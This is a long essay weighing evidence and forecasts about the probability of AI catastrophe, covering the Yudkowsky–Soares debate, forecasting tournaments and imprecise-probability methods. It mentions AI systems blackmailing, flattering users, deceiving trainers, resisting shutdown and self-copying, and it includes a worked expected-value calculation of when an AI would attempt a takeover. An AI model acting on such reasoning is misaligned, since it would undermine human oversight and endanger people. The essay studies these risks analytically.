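The two sides also use "alien" differently. Yudkowsky and Soares mean drives that nobody intended and that line up with helpfulness only under typical conditions. Blackmail can be alien in that sense even though people do it too. Human drives are not necessarily safe either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues says that a single superintelligent human would also carry a high risk of disaster, because that person would want things that other people do not. Barnett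 and colleagues have an answer that applies to Yudkowsky and Soares in particular, who suggest that they favour making humans more intelligent and so should presumably accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans.

The six cases count against the theory that training makes AI reliably nice, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The authors picked them from an enormous number of conversations and experiments, and any theory that allows for rare failures would predict at least six bad ones among so many. The authors reply that unusual cases are the right place to look, since both theories predict helpfulness in ordinary ones. That reply would be fair if someone had chosen the unusual conditions beforehand and counted how often models failed in them.

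### Cookies and a Ponzi scheme

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that people could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but the poisoning explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

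Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection in March 2024, well before the Mechanize essay, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. He imagines a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it, so the spokesman calls it unscientific to predict anything else. His opponent replies that predicting anything from observations requires a theory. "The manager is honest" and "the manager is scheming" both explain the payments, and neither is more empirical.

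In both the cookie and Ponzi scheme examples, the good behaviour so far is about equally likely whether or not the person is honest. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. If one in ten million people who bring cookies is a poisoner, the chance of poison stays at about one in ten million. If nine in ten funds with steady 20% returns are frauds, the chance of fraud stays at about 90%. Each side chose an example with a roughly known prior, but there is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate one for AI.

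Yudkowsky also argues that a theory is not better because it is easier to refute. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss has a 50% chance of refuting the second theory and cannot refute the first. That is no reason to believe that coins from the street always land heads. He is right, but this answers only part of the criticism. Besides extrapolating from past good behaviour, Barnett and colleagues ask why a theory that supports such confidence has not passed a test along the way.

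The ice cube analogy relies on the idea that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, which is sometimes true. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can predict in which minute. But people know this because they have measured the decay of huge numbers of similar atoms, just as they have watched a lot of ice melt. People who can predict an endpoint can also usually predict something about the path. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky next month.

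Another reply, from the discussion of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that logical arguments are evidence too. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a far more capable AI might think of it as well, even if present models can't. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how probable it is, because a valid argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true together.

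### Who went looking for arguments?

A reader who cannot test an argument may still find it persuasive and raise their estimate of the risk. How far they should raise it depends partly on how they came across the argument. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made this point in a January 2023 essay. He writes that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against.

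He quotes other members of Samotsvety, his forecasting team, one of whom compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full time than attack it, so the balance of arguments will often seem to favour it, even to a fair-minded reader. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the risk at one in a million will probably work on something else, while someone who is convinced may work on it for decades, so the best sceptical arguments may never get written.

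Newcomers are also at a disadvantage because each may have a different objection, and an experienced advocate can answer them one at a time. Sempere thinks a fair comparison would weigh all the objections together against all the replies.

Suppose a reader puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% and then meets a persuasive argument that one will happen. If such an argument would exist with 90% probability when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 9. The reader's odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, or a probability of 32%. But if motivated people would probably have produced an equally persuasive argument even if the claim were false, say with 60% probability, the ratio is only 1.5 and the estimate rises to just 7%.

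More arguments from the same people may not help much. Ten independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a reader's probability from 5% to 75%. But if one group would have come up with all ten whether or not the claim was true, the last nine add almost nothing.

A check is stronger evidence when false arguments usually fail it. Suppose a capable sceptic spends months looking for a serious flaw, and an argument has an 80% chance of surviving this if its claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Survival is then four times as likely if the claim is true, which would raise the reader's probability from 7% to 24%. The discount also shrinks as readers become able to check the steps themselves. A reader who can verify every line of a mathematical proof doesn't need to know who wanted it to succeed.

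Selection does not show that a view is wrong. The same Samotsvety member recalls that defenders of evolution had also compiled long lists of replies to creationists, and they were right. A commenter under Sempere's essay adds that the debate about AI is now old enough for people to have searched hard for arguments on both sides, so a huge undiscovered objection is less likely than it once was. The commenter also thinks that outside the AI safety community, social pressure is stronger against taking the risk seriously, because AI takeover sounds like science fiction. Both points are reasons to use a ratio above 1.5, though neither justifies a return to 9.

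### Danger in the limit

Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily capable AI would be a great danger to humanity. This implies that the danger begins at some level of capability, but it doesn't show that the systems of the next few decades will reach that level. He expects some dangers to appear first in limited, milder forms.

The researcher Katja Grace, quoted by a commenter under the essay, suspects that people generally treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. In her examples, people assume that nothing can resist any economic incentive to build dangerous AI, and that a regulation is worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She says this diagnosis may be very unfair, but that real outcomes often depend on finite quantities.

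Suppose a successful takeover is worth 10 to an AI system, failure followed by shutdown is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. An attempt has a positive expected value only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 5%, the expected value is −0.45, so the system keeps working as normal. At 20%, it is 1.2, so an attempt is worthwhile. An argument that assumes unlimited capability covers only chances near 100%, where the attempt is obviously worthwhile, and leaves out the range in which safeguards and potential losses could change the decision.

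The same calculation makes the behaviour of today's systems less reassuring. The AI's aims are identical at 5% and at 20%, so its peaceful behaviour at 5% does not show what it would do later. Another reply to Sempere argues that the weakness of today's systems is a reason to expect the danger later rather than never. Anyone who wants to lower a long-run estimate has to explain how experience with weaker systems would help people control stronger ones, as Barnett and colleagues do in their account of trial and correction. Reasoning in the limit therefore supports an estimate with no end date much better than an estimate for 2035.

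### Words that change meaning along the way

Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts. His example is a tax on the value of land. The supply of land is fixed and owners' decisions don't affect its value, so taxing that value should not distort anyone's choices. But in practice somebody has to measure the value of the land separately from everything on it, and that step may introduce inefficiency.

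"General intelligence" may be a concept of this kind. One commenter asks what it means to call general intelligence very powerful, and another defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, although evolution never selected them for that. The definition picks out something real, but it does not specify how much power the ability gives or how much of it a particular AI system has.

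A word can also change meaning between two steps of an argument. One premise might be that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and another that anything that pursues a goal will resist being switched off. A programming agent pursues a goal in the sense that it keeps working until the program runs. The second premise requires a stronger sense, such as having a lasting preference about how the world turns out. If each premise is 90% likely in the sense that suits it best, the conclusion seems to be 81% likely. But if the first premise is only 40% likely in the stronger sense, the correct figure is 36%.

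The remedy is to replace the word with a description of behaviour before giving it a probability. As a further safeguard, Sempere suggests estimating separately whether the concepts are robust enough to support the chain, and what the risk would be if they aren't. This applies the argument-error formula again, treating loose concepts as one more way for an argument to fail.

### What people can check now

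Predictions written down in advance, such as warning signs that rival camps could agree to watch for, are useful only where the theorists disagree about how likely they are. Suppose a pessimist gives a 70% chance that a fault developers trained out of this year's models will return in next year's under unfamiliar conditions, and an optimist gives 30%. If the fault returns, the odds of the pessimist's theory against the optimist's rise by a factor of about 2.3. If it doesn't, they fall by the same factor. Five independent, equally strong results in the same direction would change the odds almost seventyfold.

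Few such predictions exist. In *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a defender admits that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

Explanations that come after the fact deserve less credit than predictions, and often none. One test is whether the theorist could have explained the opposite result just as easily. If ChatGPT had become rude after its update instead of flattering, a believer in alien drives could have explained that too, so the flattery is not evidence for alien drives. A late explanation can still earn credit if the theory is hard to adjust. Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and he could not have adjusted it to fit some other orbit. Theories about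 the drives of AI systems are much easier to adjust.

Researchers can also test the premises of an argument whose conclusion cannot yet be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that training produces aims that diverge from the intended ones when conditions change. Developers can train models towards a known aim, give them unfamiliar tasks with more freedom, and count how often the aim persists. Suppose somebody gives this premise a 50% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if it is true and 5% if it is false. Their p(doom) is 22.5%. Evidence that is four times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false would raise that to 33%, and equally strong evidence against the premise would lower it to 12%.

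Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, perhaps because AI systems will rewrite themselves or a new kind of algorithm will replace the present one. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to bad behaviour as well as good, so the less we can learn about superintelligence from today's models, the less the six cases support the book.

Arguments for safety have to pass the same checks. The mathematician Häggström (2017) compares the hypothesis that superintelligence is out of reach before 2100 with the hypothesis that it is within reach if progress continues, and notes that it is not obvious in advance which is true. It is also not obvious in advance whether developers will keep correcting AI as it grows stronger, which is another prediction about systems that nobody has built.

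Barnett and colleagues' theory of human drives is also hard to refute, since people have done nearly everything that an AI system might do, including genocide. Selection also affects the arguments on their side. AI companies have a lot of money at stake, so persuasive arguments that their products are safe would probably exist whether or not the products were safe. A reader who uses a ratio of 1.5 for the pessimists' arguments has no reason to use 9 for the companies'. Barnett and colleagues could make their view easier to test by naming in advance a failure that would change their minds, such as a dangerous fault that kept returning in new models each time developers fixed it.

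## Can expert forecasts make up for missing evidence?

Few people have time to check the arguments about AI catastrophe step by step, and many rely instead on estimates from people who have checked them. AI researchers may know things about the technology that outsiders do not, and superforecasters may be better at turning mixed evidence into a probability. In 2022 the two groups spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the typical AI expert still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did.

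### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to Hadshar, they revised their forecasts over four stages, working in teams and writing out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

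| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the medians hide large differences within each group. Anyone who relies on expert forecasts therefore still has to choose which experts to trust. For extinction by 2100, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so a quarter of these experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's estimate. Among superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave numbers too close to zero to read off the chart.

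The AI experts were also few and unusual. Only 29 of them answered the extinction question, compared with 88 superforecasters. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* note that 51% of the experts across all subjects dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI experts' 3% estimate is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

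No one can score a forecast about 2100 until then, and no one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The best fifth at this task in each group gave lower risk estimates than their colleagues, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This is weak evidence that good judges see less danger, because reciprocal scoring measures how well participants predict their colleagues' forecasts rather than what AI will do. The best fifth of the AI experts was also just five people, and superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

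### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

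Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, who were concerned about AI risk, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. For eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

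The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, so a permanent AI dictatorship over billions of people would not have counted.

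The sceptics had little influence even on the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously. Another participant had moved some probability from catastrophe, as the study defined it, to an AI takeover.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups disagree, because each could summarise most of the other's arguments. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own list included the reverse argument, that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong. The omission matters because the same 50% guesses can give a risk of 6% or 94%, depending on which of these two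 ways the problem is set up.

### Why a good question closes so little of the gap

The participants also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would bring the groups' views closer together. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world.

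The table shows how this question would affect one sceptic and one concerned participant, the pair with the median result among all 121 such pairs.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they will find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

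Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two probabilities in the last row into a single figure of about 22%. The gap between this pair would widen to 30.3 points if someone found these abilities, and narrow to 19.2 points if the years passed and nobody did. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is only about 5% smaller than it is now.

No question can be expected to narrow the gap much more than this unless the two sides expect different answers. A consistent person's estimate already allows for both answers, so if both people thought the finding equally likely, their average future gap would equal their present one, as long as the sceptic never became the more worried of the two. The gap shrinks here because the combined 22% is lower than the concerned participant's own 31.5%. The two sides often expect similar answers to questions about the near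 future. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions.

The METR question stays open until 31 December 2030, but a positive finding could settle it sooner. The answer was probably still no at the start of 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control.

Some popular topics were useless for this purpose. The median person in either group would not have changed their estimate if the US economy grew by at least 4% a year until 2030, or if AI systems wrote successful apps and published review articles by themselves.

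Both groups expected to learn most from their own side. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of extinction to 5% by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If the researchers did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic explained that these researchers think so differently that a change of mind might mean little.

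When forecasters defer to the same few colleagues, their similar forecasts may provide little more evidence than one forecast would.

### A slow world or a new species

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a halving of the world's population, and a severe drop in human well-being. The table gives the median chance of at least one of these outcomes in each period. Medians from different questions need not add up to 100%.

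| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics also expected AI to become highly capable. They gave a median 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they expected the remaining tasks to need humans for a long time. The median sceptic's date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant.

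The groups' dates reflected more general beliefs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from a different reference class, the fate of large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real AI systems do something dangerous.

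In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This supports the idea that a person's p(doom) partly reflects a general sense of how fragile the world is.

One reader of the study thinks the two sides differ over theory because of the positions they hold. Someone who predicts that the future will resemble the past can point to the record, but someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain, in several steps, how it will happen. Another reader agrees but replies that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that when such an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, this is strong evidence against it.

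The lack of change in the forecasters' estimates would be strong evidence against high risk if they could recognise a sound argument of this kind. Their records come mostly from questions about politics and economics that resolve within two years, where distrusting long chains of reasoning usually improves accuracy. The same distrust would make them reject a correct argument about something unprecedented. Their unchanged estimates should therefore lower confidence in the case for high risk somewhat, but not enough to bring the estimated risk down to 0.12%.

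Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement outside these studies. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why they disagree about p(doom). They fell roughly into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might worry them more, or they may not have read about the subject because it already seemed implausible. The sceptics of 2023 could state the argument and still rejected it, so ignorance cannot explain their view.

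The tournament's organisers suspect that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would make the lack of movement less puzzling than if participants were Bayesians who weighed each clue. A poor score could not embarrass participants for decades. To support their explanation, the organisers report that people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

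The overestimates of other people's worry are the better evidence of bias, because they were mistakes about something the organisers could check. The lack of movement does not prove bias, since ideal Bayesians with different priors can also keep disagreeing. Making extreme forecasts only for the distant future also makes sense if the danger begins with systems much stronger than today's.

### Does any method stand behind the numbers?

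Narayanan and Kapoor are harsher, concluding that forecasts of AI extinction are too unreliable for governments to use. They consider each way a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

Narayanan and Kapoor rule out counting past cases, because they think no reference class fits. Forecasters could instead deduce a probability from a reliable model, but nobody has such a model of AI development and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The written explanations from the tournament partly support this criticism. Participants speculated, for example, that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

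Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over to another, which weakens the case for trusting forecasters on their record alone. For example, few people would start preparing if someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that an ordinary track record would not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a logarithmic scoring rule grades both forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million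 forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. Luck in which events happen then affects their scores far more than the difference in skill, which averages about 0.000025 points per question. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference. About 1,100 would be enough if every event on the list had a true probability below 1%.

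Researchers can check whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks by asking about many rare events and counting how many happen. Somebody who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none will. The result still might not apply to AI, so whether forecasting skill carries over to AI is a more serious doubt than whether forecasts of small risks can be tested.

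Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that the scoring rule may push estimates up further. The penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of their range.

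The selection effects are plausible, and the figures on effective altruists support them. The argument about scoring is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. They will get the best score, on average, by reporting 0.5%. That is the correct probability given their uncertainty, so the scoring rule doesn't encourage them to exaggerate, even though 0.5% is close to the top of the range.

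The two authors deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI, which is a political claim. If no method supports an estimate of 10%, an estimate of one in a million is equally unsupported. A reader also objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since the authors themselves predict that restricting AI would probably increase the danger.

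An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, defended forecasting by pointing out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible" that different readers understand differently. Numbers also let people follow a changing risk. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users' combined estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides of the question.

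That success involved an event two months away, with troops already gathering at a border, so it is weak evidence that anyone can forecast extinction. The point about clarity is stronger, and a mistake in the defence illustrates it. In the employee's example, somebody puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and would become worrying after an attack.

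Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a forecaster's number should carry little authority without the reasons for it, but the number is still useful because it lets other people check whether those reasons fit together.

### The first scored forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems achieved.

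| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. They are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all four. The right factor is therefore much smaller, but it still favours the experts.

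On climate technology, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against median predictions of 0.32 million by superforecasters and 0.60 million by experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy about AI may be partly due to a general optimism about progress in their own fields.

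Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's.

The tournament's most important result for p(doom) is that accuracy on its 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The dispute therefore can't be settled by trusting whoever has been most accurate in the tournament so far. Short-term skill may still matter, because the questions, only some of which were about AI, measure each person's skill only roughly. A commenter on the original results noted that some groups with outstanding records, including Samotsvety and Metaculus,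 give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. That is a very small sample, and the commenter admitted noticing the pattern partly because it was welcome.

### What errors about speed imply

A forecaster who underestimated AI progress has probably also underestimated the chance that AGI arrives early. How much this should change their p(doom) depends on how dangerous they think AGI would be. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose AGI had arrived by 2070. The table compares the respondents' median answers.

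| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Superforecasters who become convinced that AGI is coming should therefore raise their estimates to about 1%, more than four times the original figure. They may have to go higher if it comes soon. AGI in 2030 would leave 70 years for a catastrophe before 2100, compared with only 30 if it came in 2070, so their estimate for 2200 becomes partly relevant. Based on their own estimates, a figure between 1% and 3% would then be reasonable for 2100.

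The sceptics of 2023 are in a similar position. Their low estimates for this century depended on a gap of centuries between AI that can do most mental work and AI that dominates the world. If that gap turns out to be decades, much of the danger they placed after 2100 would move into this century. Most of that danger was of outcomes other than extinction, so the change would raise their estimate of severe harm more than their estimate of existential catastrophe.

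People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 25% disagree about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. An AI gold medal in mathematics is about as likely under either view, so faster progress by itself is no reason to move from 1% to 25%. Speed matters here only through its effect on preparation. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance of causing extinction because they expected forty years of safety research first would have to reconsider if there were only five. But someone who gave 1% because they think killing everyone is extremely hard would have no reason to change their estimate, even if the pace of AI surprised them just as much.

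## How should an estimate that is mostly prior be stated and acted on?

Forecasters have not resolved their disagreement between estimates of 0.1% and 25%, but governments and AI companies still have to make decisions. They need a way to state an estimate that shows how little evidence supports it, and a rule for acting on it. Some decisions are easy even with a range this wide.

### One number or a range

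Most people state p(doom) as a single probability, which is easy to compare with other people's estimates, check for consistency, and use to calculate which of two options has the higher expected value. But two people can give the same number based on very different amounts of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* entry (2014) compares a coin that you have seen land heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin you know nothing about. The natural estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both.

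Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference shows in how far new evidence would move each estimate. Under Laplace's rule, one more head raises the estimate for the familiar coin to 50.5% and the estimate for the unfamiliar coin to 67%. Someone who puts p(doom) at 5% can give similar information by saying which findings would move the estimate to 1% or 15%.

An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, often summarised as a range. It works like a committee whose members each hold a precise probability that the evidence allows and update it by Bayes' rule. One of the best examples in favour of the idea comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, who opposes it. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary.

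Estimates within a committee on AI risk might range from 0.1% to 25%. The test result that moved the sceptic to 0.3% and the pessimist to 50% would double the width of this range in percentage points.

If somebody avoids all arbitrary choices by starting with the full range, from 0% to 100%, no evidence can narrow it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the committee member who started at 25% to 50%, and the one who started at 75% to 90%. For every possible final probability, some member started at the point that leads to it, so the committee still covers the full range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepts it as a consequence of complete ignorance, while others say that nobody should start with the full range.

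Anyone who wants to learn from evidence therefore has to choose the endpoints of the range, and that choice is as much a judgement as choosing 5%. The endpoints used here, 0.1% and 25%, match the two groups' starting medians in the 2023 study.

New evidence can also turn a precise probability into a range. Roger White imagines a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the claim is true paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability for heads must now match your probability for the claim, which is anywhere from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed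 facing up.

This effect, called dilation, looks like a defect even though each member of the committee is reacting sensibly. A member who was sure of the claim, for example, should now be sure of heads. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories. People who state p(doom) as a range should not assume that more research will always narrow it.

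Ranges also leave some choices undecided. Elga describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. If the chance of heads could be anything, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so refusing either one seems reasonable. But someone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of $5. Elga concluded that rational people must have precise probabilities. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replied that Elga had not ruled out every decision rule for ranges, and Elga has since acknowledged that at least one forbids refusing both bets. Critics say this rule gives odd results in other cases. The certain gain is obvious when the bets are considered together, which is a reason to judge AI policies together rather than one at a time.

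### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes separate measures for the evidence and for what the evidence leaves open. For example, a person might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Only one side definitely has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show one is 1/6.
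- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against the claim. Two sides are definitely blank, but the other four could all have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability** is 1/3 if you estimate it from the sides you have seen, since one of those three has a star.

For AI, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not be one (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N).

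| | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the half-seen die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts would report a p(doom) of 25%, but the first knows everything relevant and thinks chance will decide the outcome, while the second has almost no evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing. The second expert's estimate is also much easier to change. Raising N from 0.003 to 0.009 would lower it to 10%, while adding the same 0.006 to the first expert's N would barely affect the 25%.

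Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. If so, the two groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they do not know. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them for their triplets.

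The formula for probability implicitly assumes that the unseen sides of the die are like the seen ones. If each unseen side is instead equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability of a star rises from 33% to 42%, and the second expert's p(doom) rises from 25% to 49.9%. So even with Belief and Plausibility, people need a prior for what they have not seen.

Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If both assign it to certainty of no catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for handling conflicting evidence. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

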